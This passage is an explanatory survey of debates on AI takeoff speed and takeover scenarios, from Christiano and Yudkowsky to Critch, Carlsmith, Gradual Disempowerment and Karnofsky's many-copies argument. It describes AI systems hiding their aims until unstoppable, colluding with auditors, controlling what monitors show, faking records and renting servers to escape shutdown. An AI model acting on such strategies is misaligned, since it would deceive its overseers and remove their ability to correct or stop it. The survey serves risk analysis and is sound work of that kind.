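Developers have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 implies costs of about $17.6 billion in the third quarter, or $70 billion a year at that rate. World output is now about $120 trillion, so Anthropic would need to become roughly 200 times as productive to account for an eighth of it. That is fewer than eight doublings, down from thirteen. An increase of about 40 times would match the world's military spending, now nearly $3 trillion.

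The new figure is less alarming than it looks. Anthropic's budget is 70 times that of Christiano's imaginary team because Anthropic sells its models, and its rivals have grown in the same way. The calculation assumes that those rivals stop growing while Anthropic pulls ahead. It also treats the whole budget as if it were researchers' skill, but a company whose researchers became 200 times as productive would still have the same number of computers.

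One reader had suggested that a project could become dominant without producing anything, since an AI that stole faster than the economy grew would eventually own most of it. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs heavy investment in people and equipment. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do well against the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change, especially a surprising one, would produce a decisive advantage. Without such a change, he saw little reason "to think of AI as exceptional".

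### Slow takeoff by Christiano's definition

In a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At about 3 percent growth a year, world output currently takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, faster than China grew in any year of its long boom, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. He argued that growth would pass through rates like 30 percent a year before it reached rates like 3,000 percent.

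He argued that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an effect. If somebody can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on a system that merely transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. By the same reasoning, anyone approaching a decisive strategic advantage would face rivals who had already gained a large military advantage from cheaper, weaker systems.

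People often call this picture a continuous takeoff because the effects of AI rise along a curve without a jump. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, since a smooth curve can climb a long way in a month. Christiano's argument depends on the claim that the earlier systems arrive years before the dangerous ones. He based this claim on heavy investment, expecting that many well-funded competitors would use up the easy gains before anyone reached the dangerous systems.

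He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception in the history of technology. He thought the best argument against his view was that humans have affected the world far more than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas engineers will try to make every early AI as useful as they can.

Kokotajlo tested this definition against history for AI Impacts, checking whether world output had ever doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One case came close. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. It had, however, doubled in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery.

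World output may be the wrong measure, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while still too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent. Total output is up 6 percent after one year, 21 percent after two and 72 percent after three, and in the fourth year it more than doubles. No four-year doubling came before that year, so the takeoff was fast by Christiano's definition, although AI had grown at the same rate throughout.

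### Many tasks and many services

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, re-examined the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom in a 2018 talk and a long interview in 2020. He thought they mostly relied on a "brain in a box" story, in which a world with little AI suddenly contains one system that is better than people at nearly everything. He found the case for such a jump weak, and much of the rest of their argument depended on it. If abilities arrive a few at a time, people will probably first see bad behaviour in systems too weak to do much harm, and each new system will enter a world that already has comparable ones.

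Garfinkel also disputed a step about goals. Even if most conceivable goals would make a powerful AI dangerous, developers do not pick a goal at random and attach it to a finished mind. They shape what a system does and what it can do in the same process of training and testing. (He still thought the risks deserved serious work.)

Self-improvement was the main reason to expect a jump, but AI may take over the many tasks of research at different times. If machines did their share of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go twice as fast when machines did half of it, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. This supports Garfinkel for the early stages, when each new task adds only a little speed, but less so near the end, because the step from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the speed by ten and might not take long.

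Eric Drexler, whose calculations Yudkowsky had used for his molecular machines, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the same institute. He expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded job with bounded resources. A translation service, for example, would translate a text without pursuing any long-term goals. Some services would do parts of AI research, including building new services, so the industry as a whole could improve its AI very quickly without any machine rewriting itself.

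Drexler's picture keeps the growth step of the older arguments but removes the single machine in charge of it. A state or company whose services were far better than everyone else's could still have a decisive advantage, even if none of those services had goals of its own. Critics doubted that people would settle for bounded services when a general agent was more convenient. So far, both Drexler and his critics have been partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, but a single general model does what Drexler expected many specialised ones to do, and customers increasingly let it work as an agent for hours at a time.

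### The same lead in a faster world

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that AI would progress gradually but argued that one project might win anyway. Christiano had said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive at the original speed. He imagined Germany in 1939 travelling back to fight the entire world of 1910, and thought it would have an advantage of about 400 points in Elo, the chess rating system, equivalent to winning ten games in eleven. At 10 to 100 times the speed, thirty years shrinks to between four months and three years, and leads of that length are common in the technology industry.

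Kokotajlo thought a project could keep its lead by hoarding ideas. It could use everything others published as well as its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets would have the most to work with, even if everyone else together discovered far more. He expected the theft of ideas to continue at roughly its existing pace, because it depends on people, and noted that the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one despite Soviet spying. Hoarding costs money, but DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI would be able to take over at 30 percent or more, even if progress were as gradual as Christiano expected.

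If ability doubles every d months and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as able as the follower. The table applies this formula to a six-month lag and also gives the lag needed for the leader to be 200 times as able.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lag | Lag needed for a ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.3 | 11.5 years |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 4.5 years |
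| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 1 month | 64 | 7.6 months |

Bostrom assumed the first of these doubling times, and the second and third come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 it reported about 3.6 months. Earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads. So Kokotajlo was right that the same lag matters more when progress is faster, and a six-month lead now means a ratio of 3.2, where it recently meant 1.8.

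A ratio in task length is a poor guide to power, however. By METR's figures, the best public models have a horizon of up to 27 hours, and a follower six months behind would have one of about eight and a half hours. Both can usually do a two-hour job, so the leader gains little on jobs of that length. On a 25-hour job, the leader succeeds about half the time and the follower much less often, but the follower may still finish by splitting the job into parts, or by trying repeatedly if someone can check the answers. Total output also depends on how many copies each company can run and how fast they work. A company with a weaker model but ten times as many computers might get more research done.

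METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and building a missile factory or an alliance takes other abilities. The ratio could also understate a lead. If an attack works only for a system that can keep a plan going for 20 hours, a small difference in horizon could decide whether it succeeds.

### Companies, countries and fuel

Readers of Kokotajlo's post criticized its historical comparison. One objected that the Germany of 1939, transported to 1910, would have run out of fuel because it depended on Soviet supplies and on industries that did not yet exist elsewhere. Kokotajlo answered that it would have overrun western Europe first and used the factories there, though he later conceded that he might be wrong. The objection resembles Hanson's about suppliers, since even a far more advanced technology can need inputs that only the rest of the world can provide.

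Another reader noted that the thirty-year figure was for great powers, which start within a few doublings of matching the world economy. A project that accounts for one 100,000th of that economy needs about seventeen doublings to match it, and most of what is unexplained is how it completes the first fourteen.

Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth sped up. He did not think a company could do the same, because one that hoarded its technology would fall behind those that sold theirs and spent the earnings on research. But he thought a company whose ideas made it much more productive than everyone else could take over the world simply by selling things. Grace had similarly argued in 2014 that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

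Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could take over the world through sales, since governments would tax, copy or nationalise the company long before that. He suggested that a government could instead fund a secret project by taxing an economy that was booming because of published AI research. The project would use all the public ideas and share none of its own.

A commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that companies could sell access to AI without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. The leading American developers now do much the same, earning money from their best public models while keeping the weights private. Hoarding AI and selling it therefore conflict less than either side assumed, although rivals can still learn a good deal from a model's answers.

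### What Kokotajlo withdrew

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake his critics had missed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 50 ideas a year, so the rival is two years behind. If research then speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 500 a year. Even if the leader has doubled its secret ideas to 200 by then, the rival is less than five months behind. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to keep its two-year lead.

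Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A lead behaves this way if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory and the rest are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

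The ratio depends on both the lag and the doubling time. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6 and the lag falls in proportion, from six months to about three, the ratio stays at 1.8. Faster progress raises the ratio only if the lag shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. That might happen if followers are waiting for things that AI does not speed up much, such as chip deliveries or export licences. If they are waiting for research results, the lag would probably shrink too.

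Chinese models have recently stayed about seven months behind American ones while METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has halved, which favours Kokotajlo's first argument. But the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, and at the current doubling time a three-week lead means the leader's AI can complete tasks about 1.1 times as long as its rival's can.

A reader argued that the main claim survived the correction, since a gradual takeoff could still end in a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo replied that the core argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress was distributed, the more strongly the automatic shrinking of leads would work against any single winner. He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive if somebody could hold it, and that a company doing 30 percent of the important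 research at the start of a takeoff could probably do so. By then his interest had moved to ways of losing control that need no decisive advantage.

### Yudkowsky answers Christiano

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay line by line in a written chat, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky rejected the inference that an almost finished technology would have almost the same effect as the finished one. He argued that chimpanzees have perhaps 95 percent of the human brain's machinery and nowhere near 10 percent of its impact. He again pointed to the atomic pile, whose behaviour changes when its neutron multiplication factor passes one. He granted that historians could always find some smooth measure leading up to an event, but added, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

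He thought this held for strategy as well. A machine that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing will wait, because people would catch it if it acted. A machine that can hide everything will act, and it may come only hours or months after the first. Nobody would see a small takeover before the large one.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky to think about the crossover, when AI first matches people's contribution to AI research. If AI's contribution doubled every year, it would add about 6 percent to the pace of research four years before the crossover, then 12, 25 and 50 percent in the following years, and would double the pace at the crossover. Christiano saw no reason why AI's contribution would be doubling every ten seconds, rather than every year, when it overtook people's. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how anyone would measure the speed of AI progress, or when in prehistory human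 intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation and habit to keep AI out of most of the economy. Building more houses would already raise output but is often illegal, and he thought the same restrictions would apply to houses built by AI. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until the disaster. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff was very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds.

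Two of their disagreements look clearer now. Christiano pictured companies investing trillions of dollars and bidding up input prices before any takeover, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his view. By October 2026, according to Bloomberg, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it on data centres, and demand for AI had made memory chips scarce. Christiano also said that the coding assistant Codex, which had impressed Yudkowsky, was still useless, but that coding assistants would gradually improve until they sped up programming a great deal, as they since have. World output, however, is still growing at its old pace, which Yudkowsky predicted would continue until a takeover and Christiano predicted only for the early years.

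### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano mostly failed to find a bet, because they agreed about much of what would happen in the next few years. Yudkowsky suggested several outcomes he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model, but Christiano did not expect those either. In November 2021 they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems.

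Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He measured the stakes in bits, with each bit doubling the credit one forecaster deserves relative to the other. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because 16 is twice 8. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, because the corresponding chances of no gold, 92 and 84 percent, are close.

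In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. By the end of the year Christiano had confirmed that he had lost, and the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had closed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the sixth problem was much harder than the others, so his 4 percent forecast still held. The article also finds the medal less of a leap than it seemed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one of the problems and came close on two easier ones.

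Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. He had also explained that the bet was a weak test, because theorem proving had attracted too little money to have an established trend to break, and his theory made its firmest predictions about crowded fields. Public forecasts also varied widely. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance of a similar feat by 2025, the same as Christiano's figure. The prediction market, which opened a few months later, stood at 58 percent until a single trader bet it down to 40.

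The sequence of results at the International Mathematical Olympiad fits Christiano's view better than their timing does. Google DeepMind reached silver level in 2024, gold followed in 2025, and in July 2026 AFP reported perfect scores for two AI systems. Christiano had expected AI to pass through the human range gradually. Going from silver to full marks took about two years, which is gradual by Yudkowsky's standards but much quicker than Christiano had thought likely. No company had the ability to itself for long. OpenAI and Google both won gold in 2025, and the two systems with perfect scores in 2026 belonged to the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

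## Catastrophe without a single winner

When rivals match each new ability within months, no project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Several writers who worried about AI thought this did little to make people safe, and from 2016 onwards they described catastrophes that need no single winner. In some, an AI does terrible harm without being able to rule the world. In others, many AI systems together acquire power that none of them has alone.

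### Too weak to rule

Sotala defined a major strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk that might do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI could gain such an advantage with one exceptional talent, such as manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare.

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI hides its intentions until nobody can stop it. Sotala noticed that waiting is risky if another AI is also preparing, because the other may strike first. Suppose an AI would have a 10 percent chance of taking over if it attacked today and a 60 percent chance after another year of preparation, but there is a 90 percent chance that a rival AI will stop it before then. Waiting gives it only a 6 percent chance, so an AI whose only goal is to take over should attack today, although it will probably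 fail.

Competition gives an AI a reason to attack early, and the lower threshold means that even a failed attack could kill millions. In a scenario Sotala called "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AIs that are not especially capable. Each AI attacks because it expects something stronger to come along, and people contain them only after catastrophic damage. The scenario needs neither the growth step nor the gap step. The power step requires only the power to destroy, and nobody has to keep control afterwards.

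The argument assumes that these machines have nothing to gain by cooperating. If people could offer a good enough reward, as Shulman suggested, a machine might do better to expose its rival than to gamble on a 10 percent chance.

### Slow decline and sudden breakdown

Christiano opened *What failure looks like* (2019) by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought failure would probably take one of two other forms, or a mixture of them.

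The slow form comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so society gets better at hitting measurable targets without getting much better at anything else. For example, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, and advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something.

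People can repair the measures for a while, until the repairs also become too complicated and they hand those over to AI. A state that stopped doing this would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano expected real gains in wealth along the way, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

He returned to the idea in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He described it as a story in which society handles AI more competently than he expected, but the outcome is worse than he expected. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when no money came in. People respond with better monitoring and penalties for collusion, which works until the AI systems find it easier to control what the monitors show than to do what people want.

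The sudden form starts with systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well to gain more of it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it plausible that it would by default. They would then spread through companies, police forces and armies, behaving usefully because anyone who caught them misbehaving would shut them down.

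Eventually so much depends on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together. Suppose society can cope with losing up to 5 percent of its automated systems. On an ordinary day, a system that seizes resources gets caught. If a war or a cyberattack has already disabled 4 percent, a few defections will overwhelm the people who would normally catch them. Every influence-seeking system then has a reason to stop obeying, even if it has never communicated with the others.

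In this story, correlated failure replaces the gap step. No system needs to be ahead of the others, but many of them need to have similar hidden aims. That is a demanding condition, because if half the systems stay loyal when the crisis comes, people have very capable help against the rest. Christiano also saw that fixing every small failure promptly could hide the danger, because nobody may see a medium-sized failure that would prompt a larger response.

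He also allowed for the older picture. The faster the takeoff, the less time there is to deploy AI widely, and the more likely the same problems are to occur inside one laboratory.

### Companies that nobody runs

Both of Christiano's failures come from systems whose goals differ from what people want. Andrew Critch put more weight on competition between the systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated firms trade materials, construction and robots with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

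The web makes goods so cheaply that courts find no harm to consumers, and company boards can no longer tell whether the firms are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying harder to keep up, but the ending stayed the same. He called this kind of process robust and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues whoever carries out each part. His example was a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's plan can be easier than holding back one member. Similarly, correcting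 one company or one AI may be futile, and Critch wanted research on reducing the pressure to compete as well as on making each system safe.

In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why any company would pursue production for its own sake if its AI managers really served its shareholders. An AI chief executive that served them could explain to the board where things were heading. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI managers to check in less often, because rival boards were doing the same, and would accept decisions that fit their wishes slightly less well. He added that small errors matter over many decisions, since 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. This holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them.

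Christiano also doubted that a company would have to abandon people to survive. Suppose two companies each earn 30 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other spends 1 percent of its earnings on people. After fifty years the second company is only about 11 percent smaller. If it spends 10 percent, it ends up less than a third the size of the first. So the strength of Critch's argument depends on how much it costs to support people, and the cost of a fixed level of comfort would be a shrinking share of a growing economy.

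Critch's story keeps a mild form of the growth step, since the software helps to improve itself, and replaces the gap step with competitive pressure. His "flash war" requires even fewer assumptions. Two countries set up automatic systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, though neither country was trying to win.

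### All the machines together

The AI researcher Richard Ngo restated the general argument in "AGI Safety from First Principles", a 2020 series of essays, and called it the "second species argument". Humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent. By the same reasoning, if humans build machines that are more intelligent than they are and have large-scale goals that conflict with theirs, the machines may end up in control. Because the comparison is between species, the argument doesn't depend on whether one human tribe was far ahead of the rest.

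Ngo thought an AI would need more than superior intelligence to take over the world. A modern person dropped into the Stone Age with only modern knowledge probably could not do it. He thought the outcome would depend on how fast AI improved, how well people could understand what it was doing, how tightly they restricted its use, and how well they cooperated.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument probabilities in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, and the period ends in 2070:

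- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best people at important tasks (65 percent).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
- Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that people still want to use (40 percent).
- Some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65 percent).
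- This grows until the systems, in aggregate, have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
- That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. In his argument, the words "in aggregate" take the place of Bostrom's gap step. Carlsmith thought that a very fast takeoff or a single dominant project could make matters worse, but that the risk could be serious without them. He gave the fifth claim a probability of 40 percent, which allows a good chance that people could fight back after the first disasters.

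*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that the classic analyses depend heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI's decision about whether to try is much more complicated. If there are many AIs, the decision also depends on what each expects the others to do. Together they could be stronger than humanity and still fail to take over because none will move first.

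Machines can gain power without people losing it. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates the two and asks what has to be true for the first to lead to the second. Engines, for example, gave people more power because engines had no aims of their own. Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments depend on machines having goals that conflict with people's, and on people being unable to settle the conflict in their own favour.

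### What researchers expected in 2020

For their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five explanations, with a sixth option for anything else.

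The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other scenarios." On average, respondents gave 16 percent to a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, 34 percent to Christiano's two failures combined, and 26 percent to war or deliberate misuse. They therefore considered the single hostile AI, which had received by far the most attention, about half as likely as the two failures Christiano had described the year before.

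Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages do not show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

About 69 percent of respondents thought the scenario of a single hostile AI was less likely than they had when they entered the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that this might mean only that respondents now thought other scenarios were more likely to happen first. They also regretted naming the single-AI scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many other scenarios.

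The survey doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, and it covered only people who already worked on the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites an earlier survey, from 2012 to 2014, in which specialists in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20 percent, compared with around 7 percent among ordinary technical researchers.

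The takeover stories in circulation by 2021 differ mainly in how suddenly AI improves, how many systems take over, and how far the systems' goals are from what people want. The table sorts seven of these stories by the first two.

| | One system takes over | Many systems take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in ability | The best-known story of Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Critch's fast version of the production web |
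| Gradual improvement | Kokotajlo's argument of 2019 | Christiano's two failures of 2019, his story of 2021, and Critch's production web |

An AI system's goals affect when people lose the chance to recover. A system trained to make the world look good to people has to be able to fool all their measurements before it can safely harm them. One trained only to raise output can start using up drinking water as soon as nobody can stop it. A system with an unrelated goal of its own has even less reason to make things look good. Worse goals therefore bring the danger earlier, but they also make it more likely that an early accident will warn people.

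### Losing the economy, the culture and the state

In Critch's account, firms push people out of production. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to the rest of society, and to AI that improves only gradually and shows no obvious sign of bad goals. It argued that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions cannot function without human work.

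In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national output as pay for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People can buy what they want mostly because other people need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose that income, and producers have less reason to care what people want.

Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI for policing would be in a similar position.

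An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful culture can become. That limit disappears if machines can pass ideas on. An early, mostly harmless case was "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

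Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two degrees of loss. In the milder one, people might grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. In the more severe one, machines might outbid them for land, energy and food, as in Moravec's robot economy. Neither requires an AI to seek power. Competitive pressure again replaces the gap step, and there is no use step because nobody decides to take over.

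Kulveit and colleagues doubted that people would notice and correct course, because each remedy relies on an institution under the same pressure. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, as Moravec imagined, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

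The tobacco example also supports the other side, because many governments eventually restricted smoking against the wishes of a rich industry. It took a long time, but voters and workers kept their influence throughout. In a gradual disempowerment, their influence would shrink while they argued, so the reply is much stronger if people act while companies and governments still need them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they assume, openly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. A backlash or an economic crisis could interrupt that progress and give people more time.

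Kulveit and colleagues argued that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its user asked. Another reply, close to Christiano's question to Critch, is that a system that understood and really served its user's interests would surely warn the user that they were about to lose all influence. Such warnings would help a great deal if people didn't know what was happening. But if rivalry were the problem, an honest adviser might have to tell a government that stopping alone would mean falling behind. The adviser would then be most useful for negotiating and checking an agreement under which everyone stopped.

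### A shared advantage at a later date

Some of these scenarios involve no decisive advantage. The flash war has no winner, and Sotala's desperate AIs lose every battle. The others end with people permanently unable to regain power, which seems to require something very like a decisive advantage, held jointly by the machines. If people could still defeat or switch off the systems without unacceptable harm, their loss of power would not be permanent.

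In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala counted a gradual handover of control among four routes by which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. In 2018, he listed a similar "gradual takeover" under major strategic advantage instead. The earlier label fits better if the handover cannot be reversed.

In Critch's fast story, AI-run businesses get every nuclear power to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three of the businesses then divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. None can dominate the other two, so by Bostrom's definition none has a decisive advantage and there is no singleton, but humans are no better off.

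However, people might also fail to recover even if the machines were not strong enough to defeat them. In one version of the production web, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. People might be able to win such a war and still decide, year after year, that it would do too much damage. Dependence and disagreement would then keep them from regaining control.

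Different precautions help if a group of AI systems holds the decisive advantage instead of a single one. Slowing the leading project does little if the others carry on, and a balance of power between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are on their side. People have more time to act, since the systems need to become widespread first. But it would be hard to tell when that time had run out, because no single project would have to reveal its strength by trying to take over.

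## Many copies of one language model as the possible winner, 2022 to 2026

In the stories of shared takeover from around 2020, the machines came from many developers and did different jobs. Language models have since made it possible for every machine in the group to be a copy of the same program.

Few organisations can afford to train a leading language model, and the projects are hard to hide. Once a model is trained, its developer can copy it and use the same chips to run a large workforce of copies. Rivals usually produce something similar within months, so anyone who expects a single winner has to explain how a short lead could turn into control of the world. One explanation relies on the number of copies the leader could run.

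### Three hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He accepted that a superintelligence might do this by outsmarting people, but argued that AI systems no smarter than people could also do it if enough of them worked together.

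Karnofsky took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need. He supposed that around 2036 someone trains an AI that can do roughly anything a person can do while working remotely on a computer. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the same computing power could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky put this at over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

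The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. The company would still own the chips it used for training. If training had lasted a hundred days, those chips could run more than a billion copies at once for as long as the company kept them switched on.

The result depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, and both are guesses. Karnofsky's running cost was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure was ten times the computing power it expected to be available in 2036. Using the central estimate for both brings 300 million down to about three million, which is still more than the American armed forces and their reserves. (He noted that if human-level AI needs far more computing power and arrives later, the number of copies goes up.)

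Actual training runs have so far been much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run one copy, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large technology company.

Copies also cost more to run than his calculation suggests, because current models do hard tasks by generating a great deal of text before they answer. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the equivalent of about one agent working around the clock for each researcher. Its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that by October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.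 That comes to more than $500,000 over a working year, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

### Why would the copies cooperate?

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then worked out what would happen, without trying to explain why the machines would attack.

Karnofsky thought the machines would need somewhere safe from shutdown, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or fake the records of the company that runs them to make its data centre seem busy with profitable work. A small safe base could support a large population of AIs that makes money, recruits more people and develops weapons, until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.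 He thought keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, because a single escaped system could rent computers and multiply. He also thought a balance between the AIs of many companies and governments would not help if the systems had more in common with each other than with their owners.

The argument depends much less on the machines' intelligence than Bostrom's did, and much more on their cooperation. Three hundred million hostile remote workers who had never met, and who relied on buildings their enemies owned, would be dangerous but might well lose. Copies of one model have an advantage over human conspirators, since they had the same training and would probably react to the same opportunity in the same way. For the same reason, if one copy is loyal in a given situation, most of the others probably are too.

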